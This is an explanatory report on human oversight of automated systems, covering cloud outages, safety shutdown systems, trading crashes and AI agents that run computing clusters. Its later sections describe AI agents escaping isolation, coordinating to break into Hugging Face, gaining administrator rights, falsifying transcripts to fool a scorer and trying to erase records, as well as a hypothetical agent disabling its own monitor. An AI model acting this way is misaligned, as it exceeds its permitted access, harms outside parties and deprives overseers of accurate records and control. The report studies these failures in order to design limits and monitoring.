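Engineers restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14 hours. A system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts took so long that they timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines until the queue cleared.

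Another automatic safeguard then made things worse. AWS's health checks, which remove faulty equipment from service, were failing on new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. The checks therefore removed working equipment, leaving some customers' applications without enough capacity. Engineers fixed this by switching off part of the safeguard.

People ended the outage by overriding this automation, but they first had to find the cause, which took 50 minutes, and repair some of the internal tools they needed for the recovery. An override is less useful if the tools for carrying it out depend on the system that has failed.

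AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer (a device that shares traffic among machines) can remove when health checks fail. This limit works a little like a safety instrumented system, since it applies whether or not the health checks are right.

### Why few people want the work back

AWS plans to turn its DNS automation on again, and nobody has seriously proposed that staff should update hundreds of thousands of records by hand. Nor has anyone seriously proposed that operators should do the work of relays, which isolated the fault in both Virginia events within a few hundredths of a second, before an operator could have read an alarm. Under HSE's assumptions, accidents would be ten times as frequent if a typical operator replaced a shutdown system that fails one time in a hundred.

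People accept automatic shutdown systems partly because their tasks are narrow. HSE's *Discipline guidance* requires a site's safety report to show a direct link between each shutdown system and the hazard it protects against. A system that cuts off the heating above 14 bar does not set production levels or fuel spending.

Engineers can also test the logic, for example by feeding the system a false reading of 15 bar and seeing whether the heating stops. They know most of the ways the system can fail, such as a stuck valve or a drifting sensor, and can often design it so that the plant shuts down if power is lost. HSE therefore favours simple solutions over complex ones. The standards require more evidence for components without well-defined behaviour, and HSE includes programmable systems among these.

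These qualities are not enough when several machines interact. The rule that counted voltage dips was narrow, and a technician could have tested it in an afternoon. But the Virginia loss depended on how many sites used that rule and how often the line reconnected, which no test at a single data centre would have revealed. Similarly, AWS could have tested an Enactor thousands of times without producing the delay that caused the outage.

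### How AI managers compare

The table sets a shutdown system beside the learned controllers and operations agents described earlier.

| Condition | Shutdown system | Learned cooling controller | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes, one hazard and a fixed response | Mostly, with a short list of settings | Only if its permissions are narrow |
| Testable logic | Yes, staff can test the whole function | Partly, because there are too many situations to test | Hardly, because tests cover a small sample of tasks |
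| Known failure modes | Mostly | Some | Some, but new ones are likely |

A learned controller comes closest to matching an automatic trip in the narrowness of its task, but it is much harder to test. A trip with one sensor and one threshold has only two cases, above and below the threshold. Even if each of the 50 measurements in the Luo experiment could take only three values, there would be about 7 × 10²³ combinations. The controller was also retrained daily, so engineers would have had to keep repeating any test.

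But an ordinary main controller doesn't have to meet the standard for a shutdown system either. Engineers assume it will sometimes fail, so they back it up with a simpler shutdown system. A learned controller can reasonably fill the same role, provided that the shutdown system has its own sensors and the AI cannot change the shutdown limits.

The company must also track how often the AI triggers that protection. HSE tells designers to consider this for any control system, since more emergencies give the shutdown system more chances to fail. If an AI saves energy by running a plant close to its limits, the plant might need an emergency shutdown ten times a year instead of once. Accidents would then be ten times as frequent, even though the shutdown system had not changed. The company could detect this added risk by counting shutdowns, but not from its lower electricity bill.

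Operations agents meet none of the three conditions by themselves. Permissions can narrow their task, but the agents in Incident-Arena often changed forbidden settings anyway. An agent may also respond to the same alarm with different commands on different nights, so passing a test once proves little. Researchers have begun to list common failures, such as declaring a repair complete too early, but the list does not limit what an agent with broad write access might do next.

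A shutdown system for an agent is also harder to build. Cutting the heating to a vessel stops the danger from growing, but stopping an agent after it has deleted a database does not restore the data. The protection has to act before the command runs, for example by blocking all deletions or capping how many machines an agent can remove in an hour. Engineers can test rules like these without understanding the agent, much as they can test a pressure trip without understanding the main controller.

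Such rules would also restrict the agent when a company might need it most. During the AWS outage, engineers had no written procedure for the failure and recovered by slowing work, restarting machines and switching off a safeguard. An agent with permission to do all of that might have found a fix sooner, but the same permissions would have allowed it to make the outage worse.

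## What algorithmic trading has shown

Financial firms handed trading decisions to computer programs earlier and more completely than operators of cooling plants or power grids did. Regulators have reconstructed several trading failures almost second by second and have tried different ways of stopping a program that goes wrong. The programs in these cases mostly followed fixed rules that people had written.

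### Why no firm could stay slow

For most of the twentieth century, people on an exchange floor made most of the trades in large American companies. Market makers among them offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They kept the difference, called the spread, as payment for the service and the risk. When exchanges became electronic, programs could post and change these prices much faster than a person could. *Market Manipulation and Algorithmic Trading* (Kornblau, Lurton and Sperling, 2012) reports that by 2012 algorithms accounted for more than half of US share trading and 60% of futures trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

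Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.02, earning about a cent a trade. If news arrives that makes the share worth $10.10, the market maker needs to withdraw its offer to sell before anyone accepts it. If its program takes five milliseconds to react and a rival's takes one, the rival buys at $10.02 and the market maker loses eight cents, the earnings from eight ordinary trades. It could widen its spread to cover such losses, but customers would then go to a faster firm. If a firm had a person approve every price, almost any rival could trade against its old prices before it changed them.

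In a 2015 paper, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured the race for speed between trading firms. They studied two products that follow the same index of US shares and whose prices briefly move out of line. The typical price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from it hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on speed largely to take the same profits from one another. The economists proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in frequent auctions, so that being a millisecond faster would rarely matter. An exchange can impose this on every firm at once, whereas a firm that slowed down alone would lose money.

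Investors did benefit from automation. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange phased in automatic quote updates a few stocks at a time, so Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld could compare stocks that had them with stocks that didn't yet. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large stocks, with no clear effect for small ones. If a spread falls from four cents to two, someone buying 1,000 shares saves about $10. Such savings are small and frequent, while the harm comes in rare, large events, so the two are hard to compare.

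### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes how the main indices, down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

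*SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (MarketWatch, 2010) reprints an edited version of the regulators' account. The account starts at 14:32, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

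High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly, probably bought the first batch. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them, so they soon began selling too. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The contracts were passing from program to program without reaching anyone who wanted to keep them. All this trading raised the selling program's target, so the program sold faster.

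A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Let *b* be the number of contracts that others trade each minute for their own reasons, and let *k* be the number of times each contract from the selling program changes hands. The program's sales per minute, *s*, then settle where

*s* = 0.09 × (*b* + *ks*), or *s* = 0.09*b* / (1 − 0.09*k*)

In an invented example where *b* is 20,000, the program sells about 2,000 contracts a minute if each contract changes hands once, and 18,000 if each changes hands ten times. At twelve times there is no steady rate, and sales keep growing until the order is complete or the buyers run out. The real program averaged about 2,700 a minute while prices fell.

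By 14:45, offers to buy E-Minis had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds. An automatic safeguard at CME then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. More buyers appeared during the pause. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares were still in trouble. Many trading firms had automatic pauses that stopped their programs after a large price move so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Each pause was sensible, but so many firms withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers left. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Orders to sell at any price were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a cent. The pauses protected the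 firms that used them but made things worse for everyone else, much as happened in Virginia when data centres protected themselves by leaving the grid together.

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the earlier price, but a sale at half the earlier price was not cancelled.

### The dispute over the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not convince everyone in the industry. CME objected that the fund company had made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest part of the fall (response reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

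That figure is compatible with a large role for the program, because CME's total includes contracts that traders were passing back and forth. The regulators also did a separate count of sales by investors who were changing their long-term holdings. Between 14:32 and 14:45, these investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the program's 35,000 made up as much as 44% of that. This share is probably the better measure of pressure on the price, since contracts passed between high-frequency traders don't need a new long-term buyer.

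But the program sold its other 40,000 contracts after 14:45, mostly while prices were recovering. Its selling could not have caused the crash without a weak market, and offers to buy E-Minis had already fallen by 55% before the program started.

In 2015, US authorities charged another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-Mini by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but it remains unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash. Although the market records every order, it took five years to identify him publicly.

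### Knight Capital's old code

On 1 August 2012, software failed at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Other firms' programs did not contribute to the failure. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of unwanted trading.

Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked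 the technician's work.

When the market opened, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and no system blocked orders that exceeded it. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit.

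The technology team then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a common response to a failed release. This restored the previous version, which contained Power Peg, so more orders activated it.

Knight's staff had the authority to intervene and did so, but they acted on a wrong diagnosis. They could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the problem, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. An automatic check could also have compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it and detected that 212 orders had become millions, even if nobody understood Power Peg.

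Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Knight's staff overlooked emails, but a Citigroup trader in London had to dismiss a warning before a mistaken order could proceed. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, the trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

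The trader checked the order, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 per unit. As a result, the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader could and did dismiss them all at once without reading them. A last window showed that the remaining order was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

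| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| The trader's intention | $58 million |
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Left after checks in the trading system | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic limits during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Automatic limits stopped most of the basket. The trading program also slowed the sale by dividing the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes after entering the basket, when about $24.6 billion of them could still have been executed. A European share index had fallen just over 4% in the first five of those minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

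The trader found the error when a different system, which measured the desk's overall risk, showed a figure that made no sense. One monitoring team was on leave, and its replacement did not act on 284 alerts. Another monitoring team's software hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had never had one. Citigroup had also loosened a limit on price moves from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for two years. An operator of a cooling plant could easily widen a temperature limit during a heatwave and then fail to review it.

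### Pre-trade limits, price bands and kill functions

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, before Knight's failure. It requires brokers to have controls that stop an order from reaching the market if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, falls outside sensible limits on price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. A broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

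After the Flash Crash, the SEC also introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. For most large companies, exchanges now reject trades more than 5% away from the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, trades can take place only between $38 and $42, so no share can sell for a cent. Trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

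Since January 2018, the European Union's MiFID II rules have required firms to test trading algorithms before use and to have a kill function, which cancels all of a firm's unfilled orders at once. Britain kept similar requirements after leaving the EU. Testing each system separately is not enough, though. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for doing this without following a trade through all of its systems.

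### Whether halts work

CME's five-second pause is the best-known success of a trading halt. Buyers returned soon after it, but nobody can know whether they would have returned anyway. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, credits trading halts and kill switches with helping to contain stress in highly liquid markets, where buyers and sellers are plentiful. He warns that they may work less well in private or fragmented markets.

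China fared much worse in January 2016. Its new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both limits on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, when the market closed after less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rule. Investors may have rushed to sell before trading stopped, which would have pushed prices towards the limit.

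A halt can also cause trouble if it stops only part of a market. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. It was hard to price a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading, so traders had less reason to buy the fund when it became cheap. A short pause across the whole market avoids both problems, because nobody is kept from trading for long and related shares and funds stop trading together.

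### Central banks on AI trading

Central banks are now asking whether these protections will work for AI. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) included AI in financial markets among four areas of possible risk. A year later, the Bank told Parliament that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was running simulations.

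The main concern is herding, in which many AI systems respond to the same event in the same way. Suppose ten market makers each withdraw on one day in 100. If they do so independently, at least five will withdraw on the same day about once in 40 million days. If all ten rely on the same AI model and it makes the same decision for each, they will all withdraw together on one day in 100, and no firm will see anything unusual in its own records.

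In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reports that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She expects this could change quickly, and considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action by an AI agent. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Breeden also asks whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

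Adrian adds that AI trading systems may learn to collude and that regulators may struggle to detect it. These are warnings about what could happen, and neither speech describes a crash that an AI agent has caused.

### Stopping a market and stopping a plant

The race for speed is the part of this history least likely to recur in cooling. If a chiller plant waits a minute for someone to approve a new setpoint, it may waste a little electricity, but no rival can profit from the delay. Keeping a person in the loop therefore costs a cooling plant much less than it would cost a market maker. Companies that trade electricity are closer to the market maker's position.

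Limits on actions transfer well from trading to infrastructure. A cap on how many machines an operations agent may delete would work like the New York desk's limit on the total value of a basket. A cloud company could also compare the number of changes an agent makes with the number its task should need, as Knight could have compared the orders entering and leaving its router.

Kill functions are harder to copy because markets have an unusually good safe state. Once trading stops, prices stop moving, and exchanges can cancel some of the worst trades. Investors can't sell during a halt, when they may need the money, but most can wait an hour. Other systems vary in how safely they can be stopped.

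| System | Effect of stopping it | What people can undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share market | Investors can't trade for a while | Some trades, if the exchange cancels them |
| AI training job | The work finishes later | Most of the interruption, by restarting from saved progress |
| Cloud service | Customers lose access | Deleted data only if a backup exists |
| Cooling plant | Servers overheat unless they shut down too | Wrong settings, but not heat damage |
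| Power grid | Homes and hospitals lose power | Almost nothing that happened during the blackout |

A kill switch for a cooling plant should stop the AI but leave the pumps running, so something else has to take over the settings. Knight's attempted repair shows that this step can go wrong. A fallback controller left unused for years while engineers changed the plant around it could fail in the same way as Power Peg. Staff can check for this safely by running the plant on the fallback controller on an ordinary day.

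A power grid cannot pause for five seconds as an exchange can, because supply has to match demand at all times. The closest substitute is disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest, which does harm even when it works. A grid operator therefore has to rely more than an exchange does on blocking bad actions before they take effect.

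## AI managers in charge of the computers that run AI

An AI manager that runs a cluster (a large group of connected machines) may be able to rewrite past logs and lock out an engineer who is investigating it. A cooling controller can overheat a building, but it can't do either of these things. If the cluster is used to run AI, it may also host the AI manager, the programs that monitor the manager, and the records that staff would use to check the manager's work.

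Suppose a company asks an operations agent to free 500 chips for an urgent training job. The agent stops several programs that seem to be doing little, including the monitor that checks agents' actions, which was idle because nothing had happened lately. The training job starts on time, and nobody receives an alarm, because the program that would have sent it is off. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio also heard no alarms one afternoon and assumed nothing was wrong, when in fact their alarm program had failed. Their program broke by itself, whereas the agent in this example turned off its own monitor while doing what the company asked.

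### What control of a cluster includes

Whoever decides which programs get chips also decides how well the monitors work. Suppose a monitor has to check every action before it happens. If agents attempt 400 actions a second and the monitor can check only 360, it falls 144,000 actions behind in an hour. The company then has to make the agents wait or let some actions through unchecked, and an AI manager whose goal is to keep chips busy would score better by letting them through. A safety team whose jobs always wait in the queue also loses influence, even if nobody cuts its budget. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training on Alibaba's cloud diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining without being told to, and that a firewall revealed the problem before the training data did.

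An AI manager may also need to grant access rights, because new programs can't start without them. If it can grant rights to itself, it can remove any limit on its permissions. Administrator rights often include the power to edit or delete logs. Immediately copying each log entry to machines that the AI can't reach protects the copy from later changes, but doesn't help if the entry was false to begin with.

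Cluster software normally restarts a program that stops unexpectedly, so an AI manager may treat a deliberate shutdown by staff as a fault and reverse it. Staff may also depend on the AI manager to carry out their stop command. AWS engineers had a similar problem in October 2025, when they had to repair some of their own tools before they could end an outage.

The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the AI manager, especially if both use the same model. A model from another company would probably share fewer of those mistakes, both when monitoring the manager and when reviewing overrides. However, it would still stop working if the cluster it ran on failed.

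### AI agents inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research and engineering its Claude models do. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

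People can't supervise 30,000 agents by watching them. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 370 a second, and an automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. If each took half a day to investigate, five people could handle them all, so human oversight depends almost entirely on whether the automatic filters pass on the cases that most need investigation.

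The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely detects it. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, a similar automatic check caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands. If the internal monitor did equally well and all its blocks were correct, about 2,600 harmful actions would have got past it in August. Both assumptions are guesses, but Anthropic could instead measure how well the monitor works by planting harmless test violations.

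Anthropic also reported that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company calls these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. An outsider could track this share to see whether monitoring keeps up as the number of agents grows.

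Claude may also have written some of the software that monitors it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators' jobs wouldn't depend on Anthropic, but they would still rely largely on the company's own records.

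Other companies have published less about the scale of their use. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and began with six cases. NVIDIA's agents and Google's AI-written scheduling rule are closer to running a cluster than most research work is, but NVIDIA limits its agents to approved operations, and Google's rule can only rank machines.

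### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

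OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had made contact through an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

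OpenAI published its own technical report, from which most of this timeline comes.

| Date | Agents' activity | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First post on a message board | None |
| About 26 May | Some agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this, but the heads of incident response still don't know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | Suspicious network traffic sets off an alert | Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
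| 4–5 July | Heavy use crashes a shared service, which agents have taken over | Staff take the service offline, close the known flaws and resume testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw and build a new board | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator rights on one of OpenAI's own clusters | An alert leads staff to stop the tests and, on 20 July, to link the agents to Hugging Face |

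OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, ten weeks after the first message. Hugging Face noticed the attack first. On 16 July it announced that an AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe.

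Better alarms alone would not have prevented the attack, because staff had already seen signs of trouble three times. They were running a hacking test, so they could easily explain away signs of hacking. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the uncertain case on 27 June would probably have led staff to pause.

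OpenAI also has software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on internal coding and not on tests like these. OpenAI claims the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for.

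A reviewer who read one agent's transcript at a time could have missed how widespread the activity was. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which passed it on. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents also ruined their own tasks to obtain information for the group, and a reviewer could have mistaken these for ordinary failed runs. A company that supervises many agents therefore needs to check what passes between them as well as what each one does.

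The investigation itself showed how hard it is to check AI using records that AI has produced. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made the record misrepresent what happened. The examples they saw were small tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two teams may have been referring to different records. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

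Some agents also tried to force a reset of their software environment, which would have erased their recent activity from the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, but they acknowledge that a successful reset could have erased the evidence of it.

Three researchers couldn't read all the material in six days on site, so they spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and it missed some falsified entries that the researchers knew about. OpenAI also set the period under review and could redact non-public information, although the researchers say the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh,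 on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

### Lasting loss of control or ordinary access failures

People disagree about what such incidents mean for giving AI more control of the computers it runs on. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a related disagreement about using AI to do AI research. Some observers think this could leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

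The more worried side argues that a bad AI manager of a cluster could be impossible to remove. It could falsify the records that would reveal a problem, lock out staff and start copies of itself elsewhere. People would then lose their means of correcting it, perhaps within days. (Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, does not require an AI that resists correction.) The July incident supports parts of this argument. The agents cooperated without instructions and gained administrator rights, and more than 90% of the 533 already active on the board soon joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

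Others can point to familiar security mistakes. Many programs shared one password, agents could reach a service that was connected to the internet, and staff let a suspicious test continue. The usual remedy is separation of duties, an old accounting rule that the person who makes payments doesn't also keep the books. On a cluster, one system would make changes, another would keep the logs and a third would grant access, and no account could control more than one of them. OpenAI's planned repairs partly follow this principle by adding two independent layers of network barriers that programs can't alter themselves.

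The agents' apparent aims also support this milder reading. A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that when agents wrote about altering transcripts, they wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. The agents were mostly looking for a way to pass tasks that may have been impossible.

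The evidence so far fits an access failure better than a bid for lasting control. OpenAI regained control, and attack activity had already fallen sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. It is less clear that separating duties would fix the problem. OpenAI closed the known flaws on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had got back on the internet through another flaw. The software that separates duties can also have undiscovered flaws. A company that split all the duties would also give up some of the savings, since an AI manager is useful partly because it combines them.

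One informative experiment would give agents only solvable tasks on a cluster with separate duties. If attempts to gain extra access almost disappeared, impossible tasks and loose permissions would probably explain most of the problem. OpenAI reports that in early experiments, the instructions and software used in its products cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This supports the milder view, but among 30,000 agents, a behaviour found in one in 10,000 would still appear in about three at any moment. The case for worry would be stronger if agents kept seeking control that their tasks didn't require, and did so more often as models improved.

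It would also help to know whether agents hide from human reviewers, or restore access that staff have removed, when their task gives them no reason to. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether agents would have behaved worse in other conditions and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI has found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run progressed, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Tighter permissions would limit the damage from such a habit, but the agents would still have it.

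Companies can hold recovery drills to test whether a loss of control would last. Staff would switch off the AI manager, rebuild the cluster from records kept elsewhere and check that nothing they had removed came back. OpenAI had to do something similar in a real case. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models, then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. If losses of control are ordinary access failures, recoveries should become faster with practice. If recoveries become slower or less complete as AI takes over more of the administration, those who worry that a loss of control would last are probably right.

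## Limits, fallback systems and legal duties

A recovery drill also shows how long people take to regain control. An override can prevent damage only if they are quick enough:

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time to act includes the equipment's delay, such as the minutes a chiller needs to start. If the total response time is longer than the time before damage occurs, staff may be unable to prevent the damage even with full authority to override the AI manager.

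### A rack with 42 seconds to spare

Suppose a liquid-cooled rack draws 100 kW and holds 50 kg of a coolant similar to water. The coolant keeps circulating, but a fault stops the plant from removing any of its heat. Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,190 joules, so the coolant warms at

100,000 W ÷ (50 kg × 4,190 J per kg per °C) ≈ 0.48 °C per second

If the servers can tolerate 20 °C of warming, they reach that limit in about 42 seconds. A real rack might last somewhat longer, because its metal absorbs some heat and chips slow down when they get too hot. If the coolant stopped moving, the rack would last much less time, because the chips would heat only the small amount of coolant next to them.

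An operator might need 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 60 to work out what it means, 30 to decide and 20 to act, or 115 seconds in total. Practice might halve that, which would still be too slow. Automatic equipment therefore has to be the main protection here, while people set it up beforehand and find the fault afterwards.

The 42 seconds depend on how the owner builds and runs the rack. With 137 kg of coolant instead of 50, the operator would have the full 115 seconds. If the owner saves energy by running the coolant 10 °C warmer, the time falls to 21 seconds.

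At the other extreme, an AI manager might draw up a maintenance plan that postpones replacing a worn pump bearing that will fail in six weeks. An engineer could spend a whole day checking the plan and still have plenty of time to correct it. But if nobody reviews it for two months, the override will come too late. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem in 2003, when they learned too late that their alarms had failed.

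The table compares four cases, using invented times except for the rack's 42 seconds.

| Case | Time to harm | Time a person needs | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack loses all heat removal | 42 seconds | 2 minutes | Automatic power cut |
| AI sets the chilled water too warm | 40 minutes | 15 minutes after an alarm | Override, with an automatic limit behind it |
| Agent deletes data that has no backup | Under a second | Minutes | A block before the command runs |
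| AI postpones a repair | 6 weeks | 1 day | A scheduled review |

### Limits on settings and on speed

The simplest protection is a hard limit that the AI can't change. A separate program or device checks each setting and rejects any outside the permitted range. Google's 2018 cooling system included such a check in the local controls.

Limits on individual settings can allow a dangerous combination. Cooling water at 10 °C may be safe with the fans at full speed, and half-speed fans may be safe with water at 6 °C, but 10 °C water and half-speed fans together could overheat the room. A limit on the room's temperature covers this case, but it takes effect only after the room has begun to warm. People also loosen limits and forget to restore them, as Citigroup did.

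A rate limit restricts how fast the AI can change something, which gives people more time to notice a mistake. If an AI manager may raise the water temperature by only 0.5 °C every ten minutes, a mistaken rise of 3 °C takes an hour. Or suppose a cloud service can lose 10% of its machines without harm. If an agent may remove only 1% of the service's machines every ten minutes, staff have at least 100 minutes to notice.

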